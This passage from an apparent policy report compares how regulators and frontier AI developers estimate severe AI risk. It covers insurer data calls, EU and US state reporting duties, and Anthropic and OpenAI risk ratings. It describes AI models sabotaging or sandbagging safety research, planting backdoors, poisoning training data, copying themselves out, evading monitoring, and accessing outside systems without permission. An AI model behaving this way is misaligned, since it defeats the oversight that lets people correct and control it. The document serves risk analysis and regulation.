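Some insurers have been withdrawing from AI cover, which is a more practical problem. An insurer whose policies exclude AI-related harm could truthfully report zero losses from an AI disaster. If enough insurers excluded such harm, the pooled total of reported losses would fall even as the industry became more worried.

The regulator could tell insurers to ignore their exclusions. The Treasury did something like this in the Ashburn scenario, where insurers had to assume that exclusions for critical infrastructure didn't apply. But losses without exclusions are hard to estimate. In 2022 the PRA asked insurers how much more they would lose from the ransomware attack if key exclusions failed. Only 13 of 28 reported an additional loss, and the middle half of those answers ranged from 20% to 125%.

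Carpenter and colleagues note that terrorism also looked uninsurable in the autumn of 2001. But the terrorism market recovered with a federal backstop and a law that required insurers to offer cover. By the time the data call began, insurers had policies to add up and a financial reason to understand them. Without such a law, some insurers answering an AI data call would be studying a risk they have decided not to take. They might still do it competently, especially if the government paid them, but they would not have their own money at stake, which is a large part of the reason to ask insurers.

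### Who should answer which question

Insurers estimate losses they would have to pay, while developers would estimate harm they might cause. An insurer that underestimates its losses may charge too little and run short of capital, so it has a good reason to estimate them accurately for its own use. The terrorism program, however, expires at the end of 2027 unless Congress renews it, and data from the data call goes into a report to Congress. An insurer that wants the program to continue therefore has some reason to overstate the cost of an attack when it answers the government. A developer that fears new restrictions has a reason to understate the harm it might cause.

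Insurers and AI developers also know different things. The Treasury can tell insurers exactly how long a cloud outage lasts, and insurers can then work out what it costs their customers. In an AI scenario, one of the main things the regulator wants to find out is how far the attack gets, and insurers have no special knowledge of that.

| Question | Who is best placed to answer |
|---|---|
| What would insured businesses lose in a week-long cloud outage? | Insurers |
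| How much of the loss would fall on reinsurers and the government? | Insurers |
| What would the physical destruction of a data center cost? | Insurers |
| When could a model carry out the attack without expert help? | Developers |
| How many attempts at misuse would get past the safeguards? | Developers |
| How long would an internal model's escape go unnoticed? | Developers |
| How many people would die, and what would uninsured losses be? | Public health experts and economists |
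| How likely is the attack in a given year? | Nobody alone |

Hail damage to data centers is the kind of risk that insurers are well suited to assess. Swiss Re's *Insuring AI* (2026) finds that construction at a single site can cost $20 billion before the technology goes in, and that more than a quarter of US data center capacity may be in places with at least three days of large hail a year. A reinsurer can combine building values with weather records without knowing how an AI model behaves.

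The regulator could combine the answers by asking insurers to price several versions of the same event. For example, they might estimate losses of $2 billion for a one-day outage, $6 billion for three days and $15 billion for a week. Suppose the outage lasts until the developer cuts off the attacker's access to its model. If the developer gives a 50% chance of doing this in one day, 40% in three days and 10% in a week, the expected loss is $4.9 billion, with a one-in-ten chance of a $15 billion loss. These figures are invented, and they assume that the attack happens. Estimating how likely the attack is would require information from both developers, who know what their models can do, and security agencies, which may know who wants to use them.

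## What must frontier developers already tell regulators?

Frontier developers already have to assess and report severe risks in the EU and in California, but no law requires them all to answer the same severe-case question. The EU comes closest. Developers that follow its Code of Practice write scenarios, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and forecast when their models will reach the next level of risk. But each developer chooses its own scenarios and scale, so officials can't compare the answers the way bank supervisors compare loan losses.

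### Scenarios and estimates in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. These include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out how a company can meet this requirement. The Code is voluntary, and a company may show compliance in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025), but the European Commission reports that most of the relevant providers have signed it.

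Four parts of the Code matter most for severe-case estimates:

| Measure | What the developer must do | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | Write scenarios for each systemic risk | Which events, how many and in how much detail |
| 3.3 | Model the risk, building on those scenarios | The method, as long as it is at least state of the art |
| 3.4 | Estimate the probability and severity of harm | Whether to use words, a score, a matrix or numbers |
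| 1.1(2)(c) | Estimate when it will have a model above the highest risk tier it has reached so far | What the tiers are, and whether to give a range of dates or probabilities |

The scenarios only have to be "appropriate", so one developer could write ten pages about a terrorist with no laboratory experience who gets past the model's filters, while another writes a paragraph about misuse in general. The risk modeling builds on the scenarios, so a disaster the developer leaves out of them will probably be missing from the final estimate too.

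The estimates can differ even more. Suppose three developers all believe there is a 2% chance per year of an attack that does about €20 billion in damage. Following the Code's examples, one could report the risk as "moderate", another as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high", and the third as a 1–5% chance of €10–50 billion in damage. A regulator would not guess from these answers that the developers agree. Even the numerical answer is vague, because it allows an expected loss of €0.1 billion to €2.5 billion a year. The Code also doesn't specify a time period or a percentile, so the €50 billion could be a tail estimate or just the top of the central range.

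There is a case for this flexibility. Nobody has a good way to quantify the harm from mass manipulation, for example, and an honest rating of "critical" may be better than an invented percentage. But this is a stronger reason to let developers explain their doubts next to a number than to let them leave out a number they have.

Two other duties in the Code closely resemble parts of a stress test. A developer must compare the risk with its safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full capabilities. The gap between the two shows how heavily the developer relies on its safeguards. The developer must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its argument that the risk is acceptable would no longer hold, which resembles a reverse stress test. One developer might name the theft of its model, and another a new way around its filters. The AI Office, the part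 of the Commission that supervises these models, would then learn what each company is worried about without needing a probability from either.

The developer sends these answers to the AI Office in a Model Report before it puts a model on the market. A model that stays inside the company, such as Anthropic's Model 2, may therefore never get a full report of its own. The Code partly makes up for this by requiring developers to keep assessing risks during development. Each Model Report must also describe in general terms the techniques the company plans to use over the next six months, including the use of other AI models, and how its more advanced models may differ from current ones.

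### Forecasts of the next risk tier

Of the Code's requirements, the forecasting duty comes closest to requiring developers to estimate how fast AI might progress. Each developer must divide a systemic risk into measurable tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do, with at least one tier above its current model. The developer then estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached. Because the duty concerns when the developer will have such a model, it appears to cover models the developer doesn't plan to release.

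Samwald and colleagues let developers answer with a range of dates or a probability distribution, and require them to state their assumptions and uncertainties. A distribution is much more useful for a severe-case estimate. If a developer gives a 5% chance of reaching the tier by March 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2028, a regulator knows it might have to be ready 21 months before the median date. A regulator given only "between 2027 and 2029" can't tell how likely the developer considers early 2027.

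The dates are also hard to compare because developers define tiers differently. Developer A might define its next biological tier as a model that helps a biology graduate recreate a known virus, while developer B might define it as a model that helps an expert design a new one. If A expects to reach its tier in mid-2027 and B in late 2028, the gap may exist only because B's tier requires a more capable model. A developer can also make its forecast date years later by defining fewer tiers, without changing its view of AI progress.

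The Code allows developers to use aggregate forecasts and surveys they produce with other providers. In March 2026, the Signatory Taskforce, where the AI Office meets companies that have signed the Code, discussed collecting, pooling and anonymizing forecasts twice a year. The Code otherwise requires developers to reassess their frameworks at least once a year.

Pooling answers would protect individual companies but could hide the most important answer. Suppose four developers each give a 10% chance of reaching some capability within a year and the fifth gives 60%. The average, 20%, hides that one company thinks the capability is probably less than a year away. Publishing all five answers without names would be better for a regulator's planning, although rivals might guess who gave the 60%.

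The companies would have to agree on what they were forecasting before anyone could sensibly pool their forecasts. That shared definition might be more useful than the average forecast, because the AI Office could then ask each company separately about the same thing, such as a model that can carry out the cloud attack without expert help.

As of December 2026, the AI Office does not appear to have announced a decision on the idea. The taskforce met again on July 17. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), the safety discussion covered monitoring models after release and "marginal-risk" clauses, which govern what a developer may do when a competitor deploys a potentially unsafe system. The AI Office wants companies to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances. Neither that summary nor CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce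 discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* mentions pooled forecasts.

### The EU's first formal questions

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, test a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. The European Commission still prefers the "technical compliance dialogues" it has held with providers since 2025, and keeps the formal powers for cases where these aren't enough.

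Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for source code, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can make the company switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. If European officials can find enough people with the right skills, they could in principle check a developer's claims about its safeguards much as American examiners checked the banks' submissions in 2009.

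The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month, almost certainly on August 24. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The legal news site Mondaq (2026) gives August 29, but Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on August 26 that more than 30 companies had already received them.

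Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety and about twenty received questions about copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms among the recipients. The safety questions covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models on the market, and the AI Office enclosed guidance on arranging outside evaluations. None of these accounts mentions a shared severe scenario.

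The EU can already request information from developers in a way that looks like a data call. According to Mondaq, a request must state its legal basis and purpose, and it can cover documents and any further information needed to show compliance with the AI Act's duties for model providers. The AI Office could probably ask for any scenarios and severe-case estimates that a developer has already produced under the Code. Asking every developer to work through a new scenario written by the AI Office would be harder to justify, although the Office could argue that it can't judge the quality of a risk assessment without a common test.

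According to Mondaq, providers that ignore a request or give inaccurate, incomplete or misleading answers can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The breach has to be intentional or negligent, so a forecast that turns out to be wrong would presumably not be enough. It would also be very hard to show that an estimate was negligent if the event has never happened.

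It would be easier to catch a company that left something out. If a developer's staff produced five estimates and it sent the AI Office only the lowest, that would be misleading whatever the true risk is. A regulator that wants its penalties to be effective should therefore ask for all internal estimates of a given risk, along with the final one.

A company may also face consequences for submitting an honest high estimate. Virkkunen told reporters that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, Rhein-Zeitung reports. That is a reasonable view for an official, but it gives companies a reason to hesitate before submitting an alarming 95th-percentile estimate.

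### California's summaries of internal risk

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

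The law has an exact definition of catastrophic risk. It is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of one of these kinds:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
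- The model carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

These thresholds come close to describing a point on an exceedance curve. A regulator could ask for the probability of an incident in the next year that kills or injures more than 50 people, but the law doesn't require developers to provide it. The law also doesn't define "material" numerically, so one developer could treat a 1 in 10,000 chance as material while another ignores anything below 1 in 100. And because there is no higher threshold, an assessment can treat an incident that kills 60 people and one that kills 6 million as the same kind of risk.

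The definition may also not cover the cloud attack in the regulator's letter. If the human attacker supervises the model throughout, the clause about cyberattacks without human oversight doesn't apply, and the list of weapons a model might help with doesn't include cyberattacks. A developer could then legally omit from its assessment a disaster that might cost $90 billion.

Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how they manage risks from using their models internally. When they release a new model, they publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

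The internal-use summaries are the closest thing in the law to a regular data call, and they cover unreleased models. A company like Anthropic therefore has to report on the internal use of a model such as Model 2 if the company's assessments cover it. But the law doesn't specify what the summaries must contain, although it lists four items for a safety incident report, including the date and whether the incident involved internal use. A developer could send ten pages of analysis or one paragraph concluding that the risk is low. It doesn't have to describe a scenario, give a probability, estimate the size of the harm or forecast what its next model will do.

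This is odd because the legislature, in its findings, described developers' voluntary reports as inconsistent and called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The law made some reporting mandatory but left standardization for later. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make. The Office of Emergency Services already has to set up a channel for the summaries, and it could offer a template there. Even a voluntary template might help, because a company would have to decide deliberately to leave the probability field blank.

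California prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. A statement is exempt only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere but careless estimate could break the law. The ban covers all frontier developers, but only large ones face the penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

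A $1 million penalty does little to deter a company with billions in revenue. The risk of bad publicity, or of an employee reporting the company to the attorney general, might matter more. The law protects staff who work on safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger to the public or a violation of the act.

Incident reports could eventually help check the estimates. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. However, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A regulator would most want to count near misses, such as a model breaking out of its container without harming anyone, but these would often not qualify.

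### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds all three very similar in scope and substance, apart from an audit requirement in Illinois. Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes the Illinois act as largely modeled on California's law and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act. Developers will therefore probably send similar information to all three states.

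The governor of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but large developers' framework and audit duties begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, the same threshold as in California (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026).

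From 2028, these developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they are complying. This is useful because the auditor can find out whether a company ran the tests its framework describes. But the auditor doesn't have to evaluate the risk estimates themselves. If a framework requires a staff panel to rate each risk as low, medium or high, the auditor can confirm that the panel met and rated a risk as low, without having to assess whether another company would have rated the same risk as high.

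The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the general approach of the three laws on the grounds that the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. This is a good argument against writing a particular test or scenario into a statute, but a weaker one against asking all developers a common question that an agency can rewrite every year, as the U.S. Treasury does with its terrorism scenario.

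### The proposed FRONTIER Act

A federal law could replace this patchwork with one set of reports. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It was introduced on July 23, 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and was still before House committees in September. A broader draft from June also included a three-year limit on state legislation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

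The bill borrows most of California's definition of catastrophic risk, including its thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. Some of the changes would matter a lot for severe-case estimates. Help with a cyber weapon counts if it isn't publicly available, so the cloud attack would be covered more clearly. A loss of control or a theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident even if nobody gets hurt. The size test also includes spending. A developer is "large" if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, so a heavily funded startup with few customers would have to publish a framework.

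Developers would have to explain in their frameworks how they use a third party to assess the risk that a model will exceed their thresholds. Officials could interpret this as requiring a forecast from the third party, but developers would not have to write scenarios or forecast their own progress.

For the largest developers (more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years), the bill adds licensed "independent verification organizations", which would judge whether a company has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines the risk as acceptable when the model's expected benefits outweigh it, given the probability and size of each. The organizations would probably need at least a rough severe-case estimate to apply this standard.

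The outcome could depend almost entirely on the estimated risk of rare catastrophes. Suppose a verifier values a model's benefits at $30 billion a year and thinks it has a 1% annual chance of causing a $2 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $20 billion a year, so the model passes. At 2%, the expected harm is $40 billion and the model fails. British insurers disagreed by far more than this about the cloud outage, so two competent verifiers could easily reach opposite verdicts.

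Each verifier would propose its own metrics and methods when it applies for a license, which makes such disagreements more likely. It could lose the license if a model it approved turned out not to meet the standard, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This gives a verifier some reason to report problems, even if its client would rather not hear about them. But PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026) notes that verifiers would have broad immunity from lawsuits, except when their willful misconduct causes death or serious injury.

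The bill's most useful provision for a common exercise would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security set the approaches, formats and procedures for developers' and verifiers' reports. The Under Secretary could perhaps require every developer to report a median and a 95th percentile on the same template, but would not have to use this power. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists the rules that the Under Secretary must write within 180 days, which cover frameworks, verifiers and the criteria for major changes to models or frameworks. It describes the rulemaking authority as narrow, so developers might challenge a template that required estimates the bill does not mention.

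Even if Congress passed the bill in early 2027, the first frameworks might not arrive until early 2028, about when the audits in Illinois begin, because large developers would have a year after it became law to publish them. The EU could move faster because developers must already give it scenarios, estimates and forecasts. It would mainly have to persuade them to use the same scenarios.

| Regime | Scenarios | Probability and severity | Forecast of capability | Common format | What is missing |
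|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code (enforcement since August 2026) | Yes, the developer's own | Yes, in any format | Yes, for the developer's own next tier | No | A shared scenario, shared tiers and a required tail estimate |
| California (since January 2026) | No | Only a summary of the developer's assessments | No | No | Any required content for the summaries |
| New York and Illinois (Illinois from 2027) | Much as in California | Much as in California | Much as in California | Much as in California | The same, though Illinois adds a compliance audit from 2028 |
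| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | No | Verifiers weigh both for the largest developers | Not by the developer | An official may set one | A vote in Congress, then a rule that requires the estimates |

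## What risk estimates have developers given?

Frontier developers have mostly given their severe-risk estimates as words or tiers. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models "low". OpenAI sorts its models into tiers such as "High" and "Critical". The clearest public number with a range measures how much AI research has sped up, which is a step toward possible harm rather than the harm itself.

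Anthropic has reported on the same risk several times. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible" for the models deployed as of summer 2025. Anthropic's *Risk Report: February 2026* was the first full report. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, although it thought the evidence might still support "very low".

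The figure for research speed comes from Anthropic's November system card (the safety document published with a new model) for Claude Mythos 5.2, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (Coulton, 2025) reported the company's planning assumption in December 2025. By August 2026, OpenAI's models had reached the "Critical" threshold for cyber risk, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

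| Developer and date | Scenario | Answer | What it covers | Central and tail cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2025 | A misaligned model contributes to a later catastrophe | "Very low, but not fully negligible" | Models deployed as of summer 2025 | Not separated |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | A misaligned model tampers with an organization's systems or decisions | "Low" | Models as of July 15, 2026 | Not separated |
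| Anthropic, August 2026 | Automated AI research shifts power or leads to loss of control | "Low" | Models as of July 15, 2026 | Not separated |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | AI progress speeds up | 1.88 times the earlier pace | Progress up to Mythos 5.2 | 95% interval of 1.62 to 2.28 |
| OpenAI, December 2025 | New models help with cyberattacks | Planning for "High" | Upcoming models, with no date | Not separated |
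| OpenAI, August 2026 | Models carry out or help with cyberattacks | "Critical" | Its models in August 2026 | Not separated |

Five of the six answers are words rather than numbers, and none is a death toll, a dollar loss or a probability of catastrophe by a certain date. The words also come from different scales. Anthropic's "low" describes a risk after safeguards, while OpenAI's "Critical" describes what a model can do. The two companies could give the same model these ratings without disagreeing.

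OpenAI has two risk frameworks, and it notes that they may define catastrophic risk differently. The newer *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its legal duties in places like the EU and sits alongside the older Preparedness Framework. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the newer framework's thresholds for harm are close to those in California's law.

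The closest thing to a common exercise is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk of "rogue deployment" (AI agents running without permission) at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month. As in a top-down bank stress test, an outside body (METR, an evaluation group) made the assessment and the companies supplied information. The pilot covered only one kind of risk, but it shows that four competitors were willing to take part in the same review.

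### How Anthropic arrives at "low"

A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer didn't intend. In Anthropic's scenario, such a model works inside an organization and uses its access to make a later catastrophe more likely. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes through the eight pathways in the August report. The model could hold back effort on safety research or actively sabotage it. It could plant back doors in code or poison training data to help a future misaligned model. It could copy itself to outside computers or keep running unnoticed inside Anthropic. It could also undermine other AI developers or major governments.

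For misalignment that arises by itself, Anthropic distinguishes three types and multiplies three factors for each:

risk = chance that it exists × harm it would do × chance that nobody stops it

The LessWrong post collects the ratings, which are again words:

| Type of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm it would do | Chance that nobody stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | High | Low | Low |
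| Unknown, in a wide range of situations | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, only in particular situations | Low | Low | Low |

This method splits a risk into steps, as Murray and colleagues did for cyberattacks, but without the numbers. It has some of the same benefits. For instance, a reader can see that Anthropic has observed some misalignment in its models and argues that it isn't the kind that leads to catastrophe.

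The middle row contains the severe-case estimate. If a model were pervasively misaligned and nobody knew, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic rates the overall risk as low mainly because it considers this situation very unlikely. The formula calculates expected harm, so the severe case has almost no effect on the final rating.

Probabilities given in words are also hard to multiply. Suppose one reader takes "very low" to mean 0.1% and "somewhat low" to mean 20%, while another takes them to mean 5% and 50%. The report's wording allows both readings. The first reader gets a 0.02% chance that such misalignment exists and nobody stops it, and the second gets 2.5%, which is 125 times as high.

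Much of Anthropic's argument depends on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning abilities to undermine oversight on purpose without getting caught. Anthropic has not seen severe misalignment in earlier models, but this is reassuring only if it would have noticed. The company also deliberately trained some models to be misaligned and found their behavior easy to spot. It became less confident in this evidence after the Hugging Face incident, which involved an OpenAI model.

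Anthropic rates two further categories of risk as low: pathways outside its list, and misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose. The LessWrong post calls the arguments for these ratings unsatisfying. It says the first amounts to the company having tried its best to think of pathways. This is the Lucretius problem again, because nobody can rate a disaster they haven't imagined.

### METR agreed, for different reasons

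In October, three METR researchers reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

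The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They described their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from the internal version of the report.

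Forecasts depend on why the risk is low. If it is low because the models are well aligned and closely monitored, it could stay low as they improve, but if it is low because they are too weak to do much damage, the next release could make the estimate out of date. A bank supervisor would similarly distinguish a bank with safe borrowers from one that hasn't lent much yet.

Anthropic's case for low risk also rests partly on its models' limited capabilities. It argues that a misaligned model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, and that current models can't do this. Mythos 5.2, which came out in November, has stronger covert capabilities than its predecessors, and Anthropic accepted that this weakened some of its claims. It kept the rating at "low" because it thought other arguments would support that conclusion even if those claims failed.

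Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with the rating but worries about the method. Each system card describes what has changed since the last assessment, and he fears that, over a series of small changes, a developer could keep relying on an argument after it has stopped being credible. For example, if the risk rises by 30% with each release, no single increase looks dramatic, but after eight releases the risk is about eight times as high. A regulator could guard against this by occasionally asking for an estimate made without reference to the previous one.

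### A threshold that came due

The best test of a developer's forecasts so far concerns AI that speeds up AI research. If AI progress doubles its pace, safety work and regulation have half as much time to catch up. Anthropic's policy therefore includes a threshold for when progress is twice as fast as it was before AI assistance.

In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. METR wrote that the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, and that it relied on a kind of survey that rarely produces well-calibrated answers. Anthropic planned changes to the report, and by August it had also updated the threshold.

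Events soon seemed to bear out METR's objection. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on internal data and about 15 interviews with staff. Mowshowitz reports its conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It thought AI probably caused most of the speed-up, mainly by assisting researchers rather than replacing them.

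METR gave a central estimate and a range, which is close to the form a regulator would want. Suppose the next risk tier would have been 24 months away at the old pace. At METR's central estimate of twice that pace, it would be 12 months away. At the ends of the range, 1.3 and three times the old pace, it would be about 18 and 8 months away. A regulator who prepared for the central case could be four months late. METR didn't attach percentiles to its range, so readers can't tell how likely it considered the threefold pace.

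In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A developer can thus be right about current risk and still be late to notice that its models have crossed a warning threshold.

In the later system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic estimated that the pace of progress was 1.88 times the earlier rate and concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold of 2. But the 95% interval reached 2.28, and when Anthropic refitted the trend 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or higher. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic could not confidently rule out a doubling on this evidence.

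He has a point, but the 1.88 measures the whole speed-up, and AI may not have caused all of it. If AI was responsible for 70% of the extra progress, it accelerated research by a factor of only about 1.6. More generally, a threshold means little until somebody decides which estimate has to cross it. A rule based on the median wouldn't have been triggered, but one based on the 95th percentile would have.

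A day after the release, Anthropic updated its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, to say that it had met the threshold after all. The policy applies when the company "observe[s] or expect[s]" the faster pace, and Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models. This is effectively an undated forecast that its models will reach the next tier.

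Forecasters outside Anthropic did not do well either. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. These forecasts all erred in the same direction, as did those of the experts on ice sheets and virology tests.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted many of METR's conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He promised a report within weeks on the company's own analysis and on where it stands against its policy. If that report included a range of dates for the next tier, outsiders could eventually check it. METR's researchers saw some of Anthropic's forecasts for a future model's scores, but the company doesn't appear to have published dates for its tiers.

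### OpenAI's tiers and Anthropic's filters

OpenAI's record is harder to score. In December 2025 it was planning as though new models could pose a "High" risk, and eight months later it had reached "Critical". Planning for "High" was a sensible precaution, but the plan included no date or probability for reaching "Critical", so it can't be judged right or wrong as a forecast.

Events in August show that tiers can have consequences. After an unreleased model accessed outside systems during internal cyber tests, OpenAI tightened restrictions on its research systems, eWeek reports. The company also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. In December, a regulator would have benefited from an estimate of the chance that this would happen within a year. Even a 10% chance might have been enough reason to prepare.

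Anthropic revised another estimate after finding that it had overestimated its safeguards. The company uses classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests, to keep people from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. In August it disclosed an eleven-month gap in these classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, and it retroactively raised its risk rating for known weapons of this kind, according to the blog post *Reading It For The Cybers*.

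If Anthropic had also given a conditional estimate of the risk with the classifiers switched off, readers could have used it for the eleven months in question. The company deserves some credit for the disclosure. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August report also describes an instance of unmonitored agents having access to sensitive resources. Such disclosures are more informative than the word "low" because they help readers estimate how often safeguards fail.

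### Why executives sound more worried

People at the same companies have publicly given much higher estimates. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated a 10–25% chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI, and that Elon Musk has put the chance of doom at around 20%. Axios' *Behind the Curtain: The AI twilight zone* (2026) reports that the head of alignment science at Anthropic gave a personal estimate of over 10% that AI will kill humanity in the next decade.

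Others have given warnings without numbers. Amodei wrote in an essay that we are "considerably closer to real danger" in 2026 than in 2023, as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the idea of racing forward at all costs is absurd, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI's policy statement repeats his call for "extreme caution".

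A company's "low" risk rating and its chief executive's 10–25% estimate of the chance of catastrophe may differ because they cover different periods. Anthropic's August rating covers the models that existed on July 15, while the warnings of catastrophe are mostly about models that nobody has built yet. Suppose the risk is 1 in 10,000 this year and doubles every year. It then adds up to about 10% over ten years, with half of that in the final year. Someone who believed this could consistently call the risk low today and terrifying over the decade.

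The estimates also cover different actors. Anthropic's report is about Anthropic's models, but an executive estimating the risk to humanity has to consider every developer, including careless ones, and anyone who steals a model. Amodei could hold the same estimate even if Anthropic's models posed no risk, because other developers' models still might.

Finally, the estimates can concern different kinds of harm. When Axios asked AI leaders in private which risk worried them most, almost all named a killer pathogen that spreads too silently, widely and quickly to stop. Axios' *Behind the Curtain: AI titans' biggest private fear* (2026) describes this as plausible but not likely, which is what a stress-test scenario should be. The leaders' agreement makes a pandemic an obvious choice for a first exercise. But a misalignment rating doesn't measure this risk, because a human attacker could use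 a perfectly obedient model.

These explanations show only that the statements can be consistent. The personal odds may also be poor estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has put the chance at 10–20%, but he has also said that anybody who gives such a figure is "just making a wild guess". Other guesses range from AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% to AI researcher Yann LeCun's view that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

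A regulator could learn more by asking each executive how much of their estimate comes from their own company's models, how much from the next two years, and how much from misuse. If Amodei attributed a tenth of the 10–25% to Anthropic's models over the next two years, that would be a risk of 1–2.5%, and it would be fair to ask how this fits with a rating of "low". There would be no conflict if he attributed nearly all of it to other companies in the 2030s.

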